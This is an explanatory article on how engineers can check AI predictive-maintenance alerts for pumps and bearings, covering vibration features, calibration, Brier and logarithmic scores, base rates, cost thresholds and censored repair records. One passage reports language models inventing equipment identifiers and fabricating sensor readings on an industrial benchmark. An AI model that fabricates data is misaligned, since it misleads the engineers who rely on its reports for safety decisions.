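# How Engineers Can Check AI Maintenance Predictions, and Where Expert Checking Reaches Its Limits

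## What a maintenance prediction says and what an engineer is asked to check

Predictive maintenance means scheduling repairs from estimates of a machine's present condition and future failure, instead of from a fixed calendar. Industrial operators use it for pumps, turbines, gearboxes, transformers and other equipment whose breakdown is expensive or dangerous. The estimates come from software, often part of an asset performance management system, which monitors the health of equipment across a site or fleet and ranks the maintenance work. The software usually only recommends work, and a domain engineer, someone who knows the equipment and how it fails, approves or rejects the recommendation. The operator relies on this review to catch the software's errors. How well the review can do this depends on what the engineer can check. Checking is hardest when the software uses signals, or data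 on failures at other sites, that the engineer cannot access.

A bearing in a large pump can serve as an example. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes six such pumps, all vertical and motor-driven, in the cooling-water system of the Salem nuclear plant in the United States. Their sensors record motor current, vibration, the temperatures of the motor windings and of two motor bearings, and a temperature difference in the cooling system.

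The operator of such a pump could run a bearing until it breaks, or replace it at fixed intervals, whatever its condition. *Maintenance Approaches*, a guide from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, compares fixed-interval replacement to changing a car's oil every 3,000 to 5,000 miles, when an analysis might show that the oil is good for 10,000. Fixed intervals cause unnecessary work, and technicians sometimes damage a healthy machine while doing it. Under condition-based maintenance, the operator measures the bearing and acts when a measurement passes a limit. Predictive maintenance, in the narrow sense, adds a forecast of future measurements.

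Sources differ on whether condition-based and predictive maintenance are separate. PNNL classes condition-based work as predictive maintenance, and *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025) treats the terms as equivalent, whereas Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* reserves "predictive" for condition-based maintenance that follows a forecast. The narrow usage is more useful to a reviewer because it distinguishes what an engineer can check today, such as whether a bearing is hot, from a forecast that no reading taken today can settle, such as that the bearing will fail within two months.

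### From the bearing to the work order

The ISO standard *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machines* (2007) divides the processing into six successive blocks: data acquisition, data manipulation, state detection, health assessment, prognostic assessment and advice generation.

Data acquisition begins with a sensor, here an accelerometer on the bearing housing. *Piezoelectric energy harvesting from ambient vibrations* (2026) uses data from a rig on which researchers ran a bearing to failure. The rig recorded about one second of vibration every 20 minutes for more than a month, at 20,000 samples a second. One sensor therefore produced about 1.4 million numbers a day, too many for a person to read.

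The software reduces each recording to features, a handful of quantities that change when the machine is damaged. Bearings are a relatively easy case because the physics is well understood. A pit in one of the two rings causes a small knock each time a ball rolls over it, and the rate of knocking depends on the bearing's geometry and the shaft's speed. *Physics-Informed Multimodal Bearing Fault Classification under Variable Operating Conditions using Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a small test bearing with eight balls, each 6.75 mm across, on a circle 28.55 mm in diameter. If the load acts at right angles to the shaft, a pit in that bearing's outer ring produces about 3.05 knocks per turn, and a pit in the inner ring about 4.95. At 25 turns a second, that is about 76 knocks a second for the outer ring and 124 for the inner. To find these knocks, the software filters out noise and slow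 trends, traces the envelope of the remaining signal (how its strength rises and falls), and computes which frequencies the envelope contains. A peak near 76 Hz points to a pit in the outer ring.

A model then turns the features into an output, and an output beyond some limit produces an alert, a message that failure is likely enough to need attention. The choice of limit is less obvious than it looks. According to the prognostics part of ISO's *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machine systems* (2025), numbered 13381-1, operators typically set it by the lead time that maintenance requires. An alert on the pump bearing may therefore reflect the delivery time of a spare as much as the state of the steel. (In principle the limit should be the action threshold, the failure probability above which intervening costs less on average than waiting.)

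The engineer reviews the alert and, if they agree with it, turns it into a work order that sends a technician to the pump. Language models have begun to appear at this stage. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) argues that monitoring systems flag anomalies but give technicians little guidance on what to do about them, and it ranks 29 language models on choosing a maintenance action after a monitoring rule has fired. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) draws on manufacturers' alerts, statistical anomalies, engineers' requests and the repairs that followed. The engineer may therefore now review a paragraph of advice based on several sources, instead of the trend line and limit that engineers used to see.

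Errors can enter at every block. Under the 2007 ISO standard, the early blocks label their output good, bad or undetermined, but the standard explicitly does not cover how errors spread from one block to the next. A badly calibrated sensor can therefore lead to advice that is stated with confidence.

### What each kind of output means

An anomaly score measures how far the present readings depart from the model's training data. It doesn't show which fault is present or when the equipment will fail. At Salem, Walker and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on healthy data only, and set the alarm threshold at the largest reconstruction error in that data. The detector had moderate success with waterbox fouling, in which river debris blocks the pump's screens, but missed every instance of a fault in the pump's diffuser.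 The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that equipment is healthy, unless someone has tested the detector on the fault in question.

Failure classification assigns the readings to one of a list of conditions, usually with a confidence attached. Walker and colleagues trained three classifiers on three labels: healthy, waterbox fouling and diffuser fault. Salem's pumps also had misaligned shafts, low oil and failed motor bearings, but these classifiers cannot return "failed bearing". They have to divide their confidence among the three labels, and may well put most of it on a wrong one.

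Some classifiers instead give the probability that a machine will fail. That probability means little without a period and an assumption about use. For example, "30%" might mean a 30% chance that a bearing fails within 60 days if the pump keeps its present load. The probability for the same bearing would be different over a year, or at half the load.

Life prediction estimates a component's remaining useful life, the time until it no longer does its job. ISO 13381-1 defines this as the time until the component's health falls below a defined failure threshold. Operators normally choose the value at which they would shut the machine down, which they set below the point of breakage. A prediction of forty days may therefore mean forty days to the shutdown limit, with some running time left after it. The estimate should also be a distribution rather than a single number. It might be given as a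 90% prediction interval of 15 to 90 days, a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. ISO states that prognosis cannot be exact, and its own example of a lubricating-oil pump shows one reason. Vibration from a faulty bearing starts a seal failing, and the seal deteriorates faster than the bearing. The leak lowers the oil pressure, which starts to damage the impeller, so a good forecast for the bearing could still be a bad one for the pump.

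How much of a prediction an engineer can challenge depends on the type of model. A physics-based model calculates damage from loads, speeds and material properties, so an engineer who thinks the assumed load is wrong can correct it and recalculate. *Research on the Bearing Remaining Useful Life Prediction Method* describes the classical version for bearings, Lundberg–Palmgren theory, which uses curves relating stress to fatigue life and is suited to comparing designs. Data-driven models learn the relation between readings and failures from past cases. *Proactive Maintenance of Pump Systems Operating in the Mining Industry* describes one that tracks slurry-pump impeller wear with a sum of two exponential curves. Its developers checked it against field data. With such a model, an engineer has no assumed load to correct and can question only the data and the results.

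Hybrid models combine the two. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (2026) found that some contain a complete physical model and others only fragments of physical knowledge, so an engineer can't tell what "physics-informed" means in a sales brochure until the vendor specifies which physics the model includes. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) counts expert rules as a fourth type. Physics can also supply missing training data. *Modeling of vertical motor driven pump for simulation of a fault* presents a simulation that its developers verify under normal operation and then use to generate readings for faults the plant has rarely had. The approach is sensible, but even if the simulation matches a healthy pump, its simulated faults may not resemble real ones.

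### Four things an engineer can check

ISO 13379-1, the diagnostics part of *Condition monitoring and diagnostics of machine systems* (2025), sets out a procedure for human diagnosticians that also applies well to reviewing software. It leads to four checks, covering the input data, the physical plausibility of the diagnosis, the machine itself, and the system's record in past cases.

The engineer checks the input data first because a faulty sensor can produce readings that look like a broken bearing, and ISO puts ruling out a sensor fault at the start of any diagnosis. A planned change, such as switching off a pump, can also look like degradation, so Walker and colleagues placed the operating log beside the sensor trends in their software. With language models, the engineer must also confirm that the data exist. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*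 (2026) reports invented equipment identifiers and fabricated sensor readings among the failures on a benchmark of industrial tasks. The engineer also needs to know whether the readings resemble the training data. Walker and colleagues built an automatic test for this, but it marked all four of their demonstration cases as outliers, including two in which every classifier was right, so it could not help a reviewer decide which of those predictions to trust.

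Engineers can use their training to judge whether a diagnosis is physically plausible. If the software reports a pit in the outer ring, the vibration should peak at the outer-ring frequency. *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) describes how the knocks from an inner-ring pit grow and fade once per revolution, because the load on the pit varies as the shaft turns. A diagnosis is suspect if the expected pattern is missing. But a plausible diagnosis can still be wrong. In one of the Salem cases, the temperature difference was abnormally high, which is a familiar sign of fouling, and one classifier reported fouling. The other two correctly reported a diffuser fault, but an engineer who relied on the familiar sign would have overruled them.

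The engineer can also check the machine itself. ISO 13379-1 calls for testing each hypothesis with targeted measurements or inspections, and for always including the hypothesis that there is no fault. The engineer needs independent evidence, meaning information about the equipment that the model did not use and that does not merely repeat its inputs. Looking again at the same vibration trend does not qualify, and the standard cautions that strongly dependent symptoms add no information. Agreement among models that use the same sensors does not qualify either. In another Salem case, two of the three classifiers were wrong and outvoted the one that was right. An inlet pressure reading, by contrast, was independent evidence of fouling at Salem. Fouling raises that pressure, and at the time of the study staff measured it by hand, with no online sensor to feed it to the software. An engineer who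 doubted a fouling alert could read the gauge. The most conclusive test is a teardown inspection, but by the time technicians have dismantled the part, the operator has already paid for much of the repair.

The last check is how often similar alerts have been right, which is possible only if someone recorded the outcomes. Compiling a usable record takes effort. For example, Idaho National Laboratory, where Walker and colleagues work, used language processing to separate work orders about circulating water pump failures from those about other maintenance. Some records also contain very few cases, since several of the pump faults at Salem occurred only once between 2009 and 2020.

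### Reading a record

Suppose an operator monitors 1,000 similar pumps for six months, and 20 of them would fail in that time if nobody intervened. The base rate of failure is 2%, regardless of what the software predicts. If the software issues alerts on 60 pumps and 15 of these are among the 20, the other 45 alerts are false alerts, because those pumps would have lasted the six months. The 5 failing pumps without an alert are missed failures.

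A false alert can still point to a real defect. If 5 of those 45 pumps have a defect that would have taken a year to cause a failure, then precision, the share of alerts that concern equipment with a real fault, is 20 in 60, or one in three. An engineer who rejected every alert would be right about the six-month forecast in three cases out of four, but would let 15 pumps fail. In practice, these counts are harder to get because a repair usually hides whether the part would have failed. Statisticians call this loss of information censoring.

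Missed failures are easy to overlook because there is no alert to review. ISO 13379-1 states that condition monitoring cannot detect every critical fault. Under the standard, those who set up a system should list the failure modes it does not cover. Helicopter operators, who use health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS) to track vibration in the drive train, have learned of such gaps in coverage from accidents.

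A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often failures occur, so that about 30% of the cases it gives a 30% chance of failure do fail. Software that gave every pump in the example a 2% chance of failing would be calibrated but useless, because it would never distinguish a bad pump from a good one. Calibration also differs from what the ISO standards call a confidence level, which is a figure for how certain a diagnosis or prognosis is. The standards allow a weighted assessment to produce that figure, so "80% confidence" may be a worksheet score that doesn't mean such diagnoses are right 80% of the time.

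### Where the system surpasses its reviewer

These checks are all easier when the engineer has at least as much information as the software. Often the software has more, in one of three ways.

A maintenance prediction may rest on signals that people cannot perceive. A fatigue crack in a bearing can begin beneath the surface on which the balls run, and as it grows it releases bursts of very high-frequency sound called acoustic emission. *Early Detection of Subsurface Fatigue Cracks in Rolling Element Bearings* describes work on cracks 50 to 200 micrometres below the surface, and a laboratory test in which the energy of the sound shifted from about 115 kHz to 50 kHz before any pit appeared. Both frequencies are well above the limit of human hearing, which is about 20 kHz. *Gearbox Tooth Cut Fault Diagnostics Using Acoustic Emission and Vibration Sensors* explains that an ordinary accelerometer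 may also miss the crack, because the emission can lie above its range and a small crack may not yet change how the structure vibrates. An engineer who inspects the pump and finds nothing has therefore not refuted the alert. But the mechanism is accepted, and a second acoustic sensor or a teardown could test the alert.

An AI system's training data may contain more failures than any one person will see. Idaho National Laboratory combined pump data and faults from Salem and the neighbouring Hope Creek plant using federated transfer learning, which trains a shared model across sites without pooling their raw data. Even with only two sites, the second site's cases could easily double the evidence on a fault that occurred once in a decade at the first. The engineer can follow this reasoning, ask to see the earlier cases, and judge whether those pumps resemble this one. If the other site's owner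 or the vendor will not release the cases, the engineer can check only the system's overall record.

Or the software may rely on a pattern for which engineers have no accepted mechanism. In the Salem study, one classifier, a random forest (which combines the results of many decision trees), leaned heavily towards diagnosing a diffuser fault whenever the temperature of a motor bearing was between 90.56 and 107.91°F, about 32 to 42°C. Walker and colleagues trace this to the historical data, in which the readings from the diffuser fault fall between the clusters for healthy and fouled pumps. They give no physical reason why a damaged diffuser should keep a motor bearing in that range. The diagnosis was correct, but the training data held very few readings from diffuser faults, and the temperature range might reflect only the weather in the weeks when the fault occurred. The engineer can confirm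 that the thermometer works and that the bearing is at 100°F, but neither fact shows whether the pattern is real. To find out, someone has to open some pumps that show the pattern and some that do not, and compare what they find.

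## What outcomes can prove about a predicted probability

An engineer who cannot test a pattern directly can still check how the system's past predictions turned out. Suppose the software gives a pump bearing a 30% chance of failing within 60 days, the operator leaves the pump running, and the bearing fails on day 40. The failure doesn't show that the prediction was right, because bearings with a true chance of 10% or 60% also fail sometimes. Survival wouldn't have shown it was wrong either, since a bearing with a 30% chance of failing will probably survive.

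A single outcome carries a little information. Suppose the engineer thinks the true chance of failure is either 30% or 20%, and finds the two equally plausible. A failure is 1.5 times as likely at 30% as at 20%, so after a failure the engineer should be 60% confident that the true chance is 30%. After a survival, that confidence should fall to about 47%. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

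### Scoring many predictions

With many outcomes, an analyst can check the system's calibration, which requires that for every stated probability p,

P(failure | stated probability = p) = p.

Discrimination is a separate property: the system gives higher probabilities to machines that fail than to machines that don't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). If one picks at random a machine that failed and a machine that survived,

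AUC = P(the failed machine had the higher stated probability),

with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. A system that halved all its probabilities would keep its AUC and lose its calibration. Conversely, a system that states only the base rate is calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. For this reason *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting readable rules from large sets of decision trees, recommends reporting a proper scoring rule alongside any measure of calibration.

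A scoring rule assigns each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Let pᵢ be the stated probability for machine i, and let yᵢ be 1 if it fails and 0 if it survives. Over N forecasts, the two commonest rules are

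Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Logarithmic score = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower Brier and logarithmic scores are better. A forecast that a bearing has a 30% chance of failing adds 0.49 to the Brier sum if the bearing fails and 0.09 if it survives. The logarithmic penalties are 1.20 and 0.36.

Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true probability. Under the Brier score, if the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster cannot reduce q(1 − q), which comes from chance, so the penalty is lowest only when p equals q. Modest errors are hard to detect because they raise the expected penalty so little. Stating 30% when the truth is 20% raises it from 0.16 to 0.17, a difference that chance can easily hide over a few dozen outcomes.

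The Brier score also splits into two parts, as *Proper Calibeating* (2026) explains. Group the forecasts by stated probability, so that nₖ machines received pₖ and a share oₖ of them failed. Then

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)² + Σ (nₖ/N) oₖ(1 − oₖ).

The left-hand sum is the calibration score and the right-hand sum is the refinement score. An analyst can remove a calibration error by relabelling predictions. If 20% of the cases labelled "30%" fail, the analyst can label such cases "20%" from then on. Relabelling does not improve refinement, which improves only if the system gets better at separating machines that will fail from those that won't.

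The choice of scoring rule matters most for missed failures. Suppose that before a pump failed, one system had given it a 5% chance of failure and a rival had given it 0.1%. The Brier penalties are almost the same, at 0.90 and 1.00, but the logarithmic penalties are 3.0 and 6.9. If the rival had given 0%, its logarithmic penalty would be infinite, as *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes. The logarithmic score suits critical equipment better, because confidently ruling out a failure that then happens can do great harm there, but one bad forecast can dominate a system's overall score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so an operator comparing two vendors should choose the rule before seeing the results.

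### How many alerts a test needs

Suppose a system has attached a 30% probability to a series of alerts, and the operator suspects that the true rate is 20%. The operator will accept a 5% risk of rejecting the 30% figure if it is correct, and wants an 80% chance of rejecting it if the true rate is 20%. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. With p₀ = 0.3 and p₁ = 0.2, the standard approximation for the number of alerts is

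n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

which comes to about 119. Among 119 such alerts the operator would expect about 36 failures at a true rate of 30% and about 24 at 20%, and would reject the stated figure after 27 or fewer.

A site with one such alert a month would need ten years to run this test, and it would have to leave every machine running to see what happened. The formula also assumes the cases are independent. Ten alerts during one heatwave, or five on the same pump, provide less evidence than the same number of independent alerts.

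Smaller probabilities need larger samples. To tell a stated 2% from a true 1% with the same error rates takes nearly 1,000 cases. The operator would also have to repeat the exercise for each probability the system uses, unless the analyst is willing to assume that miscalibration follows a simple curve. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* uses one with two parameters:

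logit(π) = a + b logit(p), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Here p is the stated probability and π the corrected one. A calibrated system has a = 0 and b = 1, and b below 1 means the stated probabilities are too extreme. The method uses every forecast to estimate just a and b, so it needs far fewer cases, but it can fail to detect a system whose probabilities are wrong only in one range.

### Why most alerts can be false

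Even a system that detects nearly every failure can issue mostly false alerts. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 pumps has a failure rate of 1% a month, and the software issues alerts for 90% of the pumps that would fail within the month and 5% of those that wouldn't. For simplicity, assume that only the pumps that would fail have real faults.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would fail within the month | 9 | 1 | 10 |
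| Would not fail | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
| Total | about 59 | about 941 | 1,000 |

Precision is 9 in 59, or about 15%. In general, with detection rate d, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

precision = db / (db + f(1 − b)).

The false alerts outnumber the true ones because there are 99 sound pumps for every failing pump, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false alerts. Detecting every failing pump would raise precision only to 17%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 27%. If the operator used the same model on a fleet of worn pumps with a monthly failure rate of 5%, precision would reach 49%. An engineer can learn little from another site's precision figure without knowing the base rate there.

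The AUC conceals all this. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026), a study of weather forecasts, notes that AUC has no explicit dependence on the base rate. If the software gives only two outputs, alert and no alert, its AUC on this fleet is 0.925, which would look excellent in a sales brochure. The same weather study also uses the Brier skill score, which measures the improvement over a forecaster who always states the base rate:

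Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / (b(1 − b)).

If the software gives a probability of 15% for each pump with an alert and 0.1% for each of the others, it is close to perfectly calibrated, but its Brier skill score is only about 13%. An AUC of 0.925, a precision of 15% and a skill score of 13% all describe the same software, and none of them is enough to decide whether an engineer should approve the next work order.

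### When an alert is worth acting on

That decision depends on costs. Let C be the cost of intervening now, and L the loss that intervention avoids if the pump would otherwise have failed. An operator who waits faces an expected loss of pL, where p is the probability of failure. Intervening is cheaper on average when pL is greater than C, so the action threshold is

p* = C / L.

Suppose a planned bearing replacement costs $5,000 and avoids a $100,000 loss if the bearing was about to fail. The threshold for replacing the bearing is then 5%, and an alert with a 15% chance of being right is well above it. Replacing the bearings on all 59 pumps costs $295,000 and avoids nine failures that would have cost $900,000 in total. Fifty of the replacements were unnecessary, but the policy was correct because nobody could tell in advance which fifty. An engineer who starts rejecting alerts because most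 of the earlier ones were false would lose the operator money. If a failure cost only $20,000, the threshold would be 25%, and the operator would be spending $295,000 to avoid $180,000 in losses.

An inspection is often cheaper than a replacement. If it costs $500 and reliably shows whether the bearing is failing, and the operator replaces only failing bearings, the threshold for inspecting is 500 / (100,000 − 5,000), or about 0.5%. Many alerts that don't justify a replacement therefore still justify an inspection. The calculation doesn't hold if the inspection can miss the fault, such as a crack beneath the surface.

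C is easy to underestimate. *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (2023) judges algorithms by the cost of the replacements they lead to, and treats replacement just before failure as ideal because anything earlier wastes useful life. It assumes that a new component is always available. If a spare takes months to arrive, waiting costs more, so the threshold falls. Maintenance can also cause failures, and an operator should count that risk as part of C. A paper on Reliabilityweb, a site for maintenance professionals, describes overhauls as invasive work that upsets stable systems and is likely to cause early failures.

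*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends assessing discrimination, calibration and utility, where utility means whether the model leads to better decisions on average. The guide was written for medicine, but its advice applies equally to maintenance. Calibration matters most near the action threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the engineer would approve the repair whether the true chance was 20% or 30%, so the operator need not collect 119 outcomes to tell those two apart. The operator only needs to show that the true rate is above 5%, and 14 alerts may be enough for that. Three or more failures among 14 pumps would occur about 3% of the time if the true rate were 5%, and about 84% of the time if it were 30%.

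When a failure could kill someone, L is so large that the threshold is close to zero. Almost all alerts under a correct policy for such equipment will be false, and the important measure is how many failures the system misses.

### Showing that a system rarely misses

Only failures provide evidence about how often a system detects failures. Suppose an operator wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a system detects at least 90% of them. If the true detection rate were 90%, the chance of detecting n failures in a row would be 0.9ⁿ. That falls below 5% at n = 29, so 29 failures are enough if the system detects them all. If it misses one, the operator needs 46 failures in total.

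The 1,000-pump fleet would produce 29 failures in about three months. The cooling-water system at Salem has six pumps, which would take about 40 years at the same failure rate. Even a prediction system that detects 99% of failures can fail the test by bad luck, because it has about a one in four chance of missing at least one of the 29.

Showing that a system meets a stricter target takes far more failures. If the system has missed none of n failures, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. (It comes from solving (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small miss rate m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.) To show a miss rate below 1%, an operator therefore needs about 300 failures, all of them detected.

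Healthy machines can't make up the shortfall. Suppose 300 pumps without alerts all survive the month. By the rule of three, the chance of failure for a pump without an alert is probably below 1%. But 1% is the base rate in this fleet, so the operator has learned little that they didn't know without the software. A vendor who reports thousands of correct all-clears may have shown nothing about how well the software detects failures.

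By the same rule, an operator would need thirty million hours without a critical failure to show from operating experience alone that such failures occur less than once in ten million hours. A single machine would take more than 3,000 years to run that long.

### Repairs that hide the outcome

All these calculations assume that somebody sees what happens to each pump. In practice, a good alert usually leads to a repair, so engineers learn only that the part lasted at least until then. Statisticians call this right censoring, and *SurvCF(t)* (2026), a paper on explaining predictions of machine lifetimes, describes it as the dominant case in predictive maintenance.

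Suppose the operator of the 1,000 pumps repairs all 59 that have alerts. By the end of the month, it has recorded 59 repairs and one failure, on a pump without an alert. A sceptic could say that the system missed the only actual failure. The vendor could say that it prevented 59 failures and detected 59 out of 60, or 98%. In fact, the system prevented nine failures and detected nine out of ten, or 90%, but the recorded outcomes fit all three accounts. A teardown inspection of the removed bearings could narrow the range by showing which had a real fault. Even then, engineers couldn't tell from a crack in a bearing whether it would have caused a failure within the month.

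Some records list the repair date as the failure date. *Dependability of Sensor Networks for Industrial Prognostics and Health Management* (2017) describes this mistake in predictions of remaining useful life. A model trained on such records learns when the plant tends to repair its machines. It may predict those dates very accurately without helping engineers decide whether to change them.

Ignoring the machines that have not failed is also a mistake, because it makes machines seem shorter-lived than they are. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a United Airlines book sponsored by the US Department of Defense, gives the example of 50 new jet engines that the airline followed for up to 2,000 operating hours. Twenty-one failed, at an average age of 861 hours, and the other 29 were still running at 2,000 hours. Together the 50 engines ran for 76,076 hours, or 3,623 hours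 per failure, which is more than four times the average age of the engines that failed.

Censoring also removes the most informative readings. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) models bearing wear as growing with the cube of age, so most of the damage appears late. If the operator always replaces a bearing halfway through its life, the remaining readings hold only 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the information in a complete record. Estimating the bearing's condition as well as complete records allow then takes 32 times as many partial records. Predicting the failure date takes 128 times as many, according to the paper's formula for that task. The number of extra records needed depends on the wear curve. With replacement at 60% of life, the cubic curve requires 13 times as many records, while under the paper's exponential curve the partial records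 keep 96% of the information.

### What survival analysis can recover

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that handles incomplete lifetimes. Its basic tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, uses each machine for as long as somebody observed it. Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025), in *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*, give the formula:

S(t) = Π (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ), multiplying over all failure times up to t.

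S(t) is the estimated chance that a machine survives beyond time t, dⱼ is the number of machines that fail at the j-th failure time, and nⱼ is the number still under observation just before that time.

Two of five pumps fail, one after two months and one after five. The operator repairs two others before they fail, one after three months and one after six, and the last is still running at eight months. At two months, one of the five pumps fails, so four-fifths survive. At five months, one of the three pumps still under observation fails, so two-thirds of those survive. The estimated chance of lasting beyond five months is 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%. Leaving out the two repaired pumps would give 33%, and counting repairs as failures would give 40%.

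The Kaplan–Meier estimator works well when the operator replaces parts on a fixed schedule. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) considers a plant that replaces all its machines at set times, whatever their condition. An analyst who used only the observed failures would underestimate the typical lifetime, because the schedule most often prevents the failures of long-lived machines. The plant would then replace machines too often. The estimator corrects for this because a machine that reaches the replacement date is no more likely to be close to failure than any other machine of that age.

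The estimator assumes independent censoring, which means that a machine's repair at a certain time reveals nothing about its future except that it had lasted until then. Alerts break this assumption because they are supposed to identify machines that are close to failure. If the software works, the repaired pumps were closer to failure than the pumps still running, and the estimator will overstate how long pumps last because it treats the two groups as alike. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) calls the assumption "unreasonable" for preventive maintenance even without software, because crews use what they know about a unit's condition to avoid failures.

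More data of the same kind won't solve the problem. If two plants had repairs and observed failures on the same dates, their records would be identical, even if every repaired pump would, without repair, have failed the next day at one plant and run for ten more years at the other. The 2007 paper explains that without some assumption about how repair times relate to failure times, nobody can recover the distribution of failure times from any number of such records.

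One possible assumption, called random signs censoring, is that a machine gives some sign before it fails and that the crew's chance of noticing the sign does not depend on the machine's age. The failures that the crew does not prevent are then a fair sample of all failures, so the analyst can estimate lifetimes from those alone. The same method gives wrong estimates when the operator removes parts on a fixed schedule, so the right analysis depends on why the operator removed the part.

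The assumption fits poorly when software gives many false alerts. In the example fleet, a sound pump has a 5% chance of a false alert each month. If these chances are independent from month to month, a pump that would last a year has a 46% chance of at least one false alert before it fails, and a pump that would last five years has a 95% chance. Long-lived pumps are therefore much more likely to disappear from the record, and the remaining recorded failures will again make pumps look short-lived.

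### Weighting the machines that nobody repaired

Inverse-probability weighting uses machines that received an alert but no repair to stand in for similar machines that the operator repaired. Suppose the operator can repair only 39 of the 59 pumps with alerts and chooses them at random. Of the 20 left running, three fail. Each of these 20 pumps had about a one in three chance of not being repaired, so the analyst counts each about three times. The analyst therefore estimates that about nine of the 59 pumps would have failed without repair, which matches the true number.

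Lillelund and colleagues describe how the same idea adapts the Brier score to censored data. Let G(t) be the chance that a machine goes without repair until time t. To score forecasts of survival to a date t*, the analyst gives each machine a weight. A machine that fails at time t, before t*, gets 1/G(t). A machine still running at t* gets 1/G(t*), and one that the operator repaired before t* without a failure gets zero.

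*Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) deals with the same problem in medicine, where doctors treat the patients who look most at risk. It lists three assumptions behind the method: exchangeability, consistency and positivity.

Exchangeability means that among machines with the same recorded history, the choice of which to repair is unrelated to which would have failed without repair. It does not hold if an engineer hears a grinding noise, orders a repair and never records the noise. *Semiparametric estimation of structural failure time model in continuous-time processes* (2018) says that the corresponding assumption holds if the recorded history includes every factor that affects both failure and loss from observation. Few maintenance records are that complete, since engineers may discuss their reasons for approving a repair without writing them down.

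Consistency means that what happens to a pump left running is what would have happened without intervention. Operators can easily violate consistency without touching the bearing, for example by reducing the load on a suspect pump while it waits for a spare. If the pump survives, engineers learn little about how it would have fared at full load.

Positivity means that every kind of pump has some chance of going unrepaired. If engineers repair every pump with an alert, that chance is zero for those pumps, and their weight becomes one divided by zero. The weighting method uses similar unrepaired pumps to represent the repaired ones, but this policy leaves none. Pumps without alerts can't fill that role, because the software issued alerts for pumps that looked different from them. An analyst can still fit a model to the pumps without alerts and extrapolate to the rest, but the resulting estimate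 would rest on the model rather than on observed outcomes for unrepaired pumps with alerts.

Weighting becomes unreliable well before the operator repairs everything. If one pump in 50 escapes repair, that pump counts 50 times, and its outcome alone can determine whether the software looks good or bad. Lillelund and colleagues tested the weighted Brier score on simulated data with known failure times. Its error grew as the link between failure and censoring became stronger. With a moderately strong link, the error also rose steeply once more than about 80% of the cases were censored.

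Their alternative describes the link with a copula, a formula that joins two separate probability distributions into one, and then estimates when each censored case would have failed. They tested it on 12 datasets by adding artificial censoring to cases with known outcomes, and it reduced the error by a modest 12–16% on average compared with weighting. The analyst still has to choose the copula and its strength, which can't be determined from the maintenance records. In the simulations the method did better than weighting even with the wrong copula, but nobody can check whether this holds at a plant where the true failure times are missing.

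Plants sometimes produce usable evidence by accident. A shortage of spares may leave some pumps running for weeks after an alert, for reasons unrelated to their condition. If the operator records which pumps kept running and whether anyone changed their load, an analyst can weight their actual outcomes. An operator can also produce this kind of evidence deliberately by inspecting machines at random.

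### Resnikoff's conundrum

Operators have the best reason to repair every machine with an alert when a failure could kill people. Data on those failures are missing because operators have to prevent them. The mathematician Howard Resnikoff, who wrote a companion volume to *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, argued in 1978 that maintenance planners most want information about critical failures, but that collecting it is "in principle unacceptable and is evidence of the failure of the maintenance program" (quoted by Reliabilityweb). No organisation can accept deaths in exchange for better data, so planners must design the policy without the experience that would show whether it works.

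Nowlan and Heap reach the same conclusion from airline practice. They recommend that a study of operating data cover a period with at least 20 failures. For a failure with serious consequences, they write, "this body of data will not exist", because the operator has to act after the first failure or the first few. Failures with minor consequences produce plenty of data, because operators let them happen, but preventing them gains little. Nowlan and Heap therefore find statistical analysis most useful for failures in between, where no single failure is a disaster but the total cost is high.

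Predictive software follows the same pattern. Its record will be longest for cheap, common faults and shortest for the failures that justified buying it. An overall accuracy figure will mostly reflect the cheap faults, so an engineer reviewing an alert about a critical failure should ask for the record on that failure alone. Many plants will have almost no such record. The Reliabilityweb paper adds that large industrial processes usually have only one or two machines of any type, and that operators keep modifying them, so even a long history may describe a machine that has since changed.

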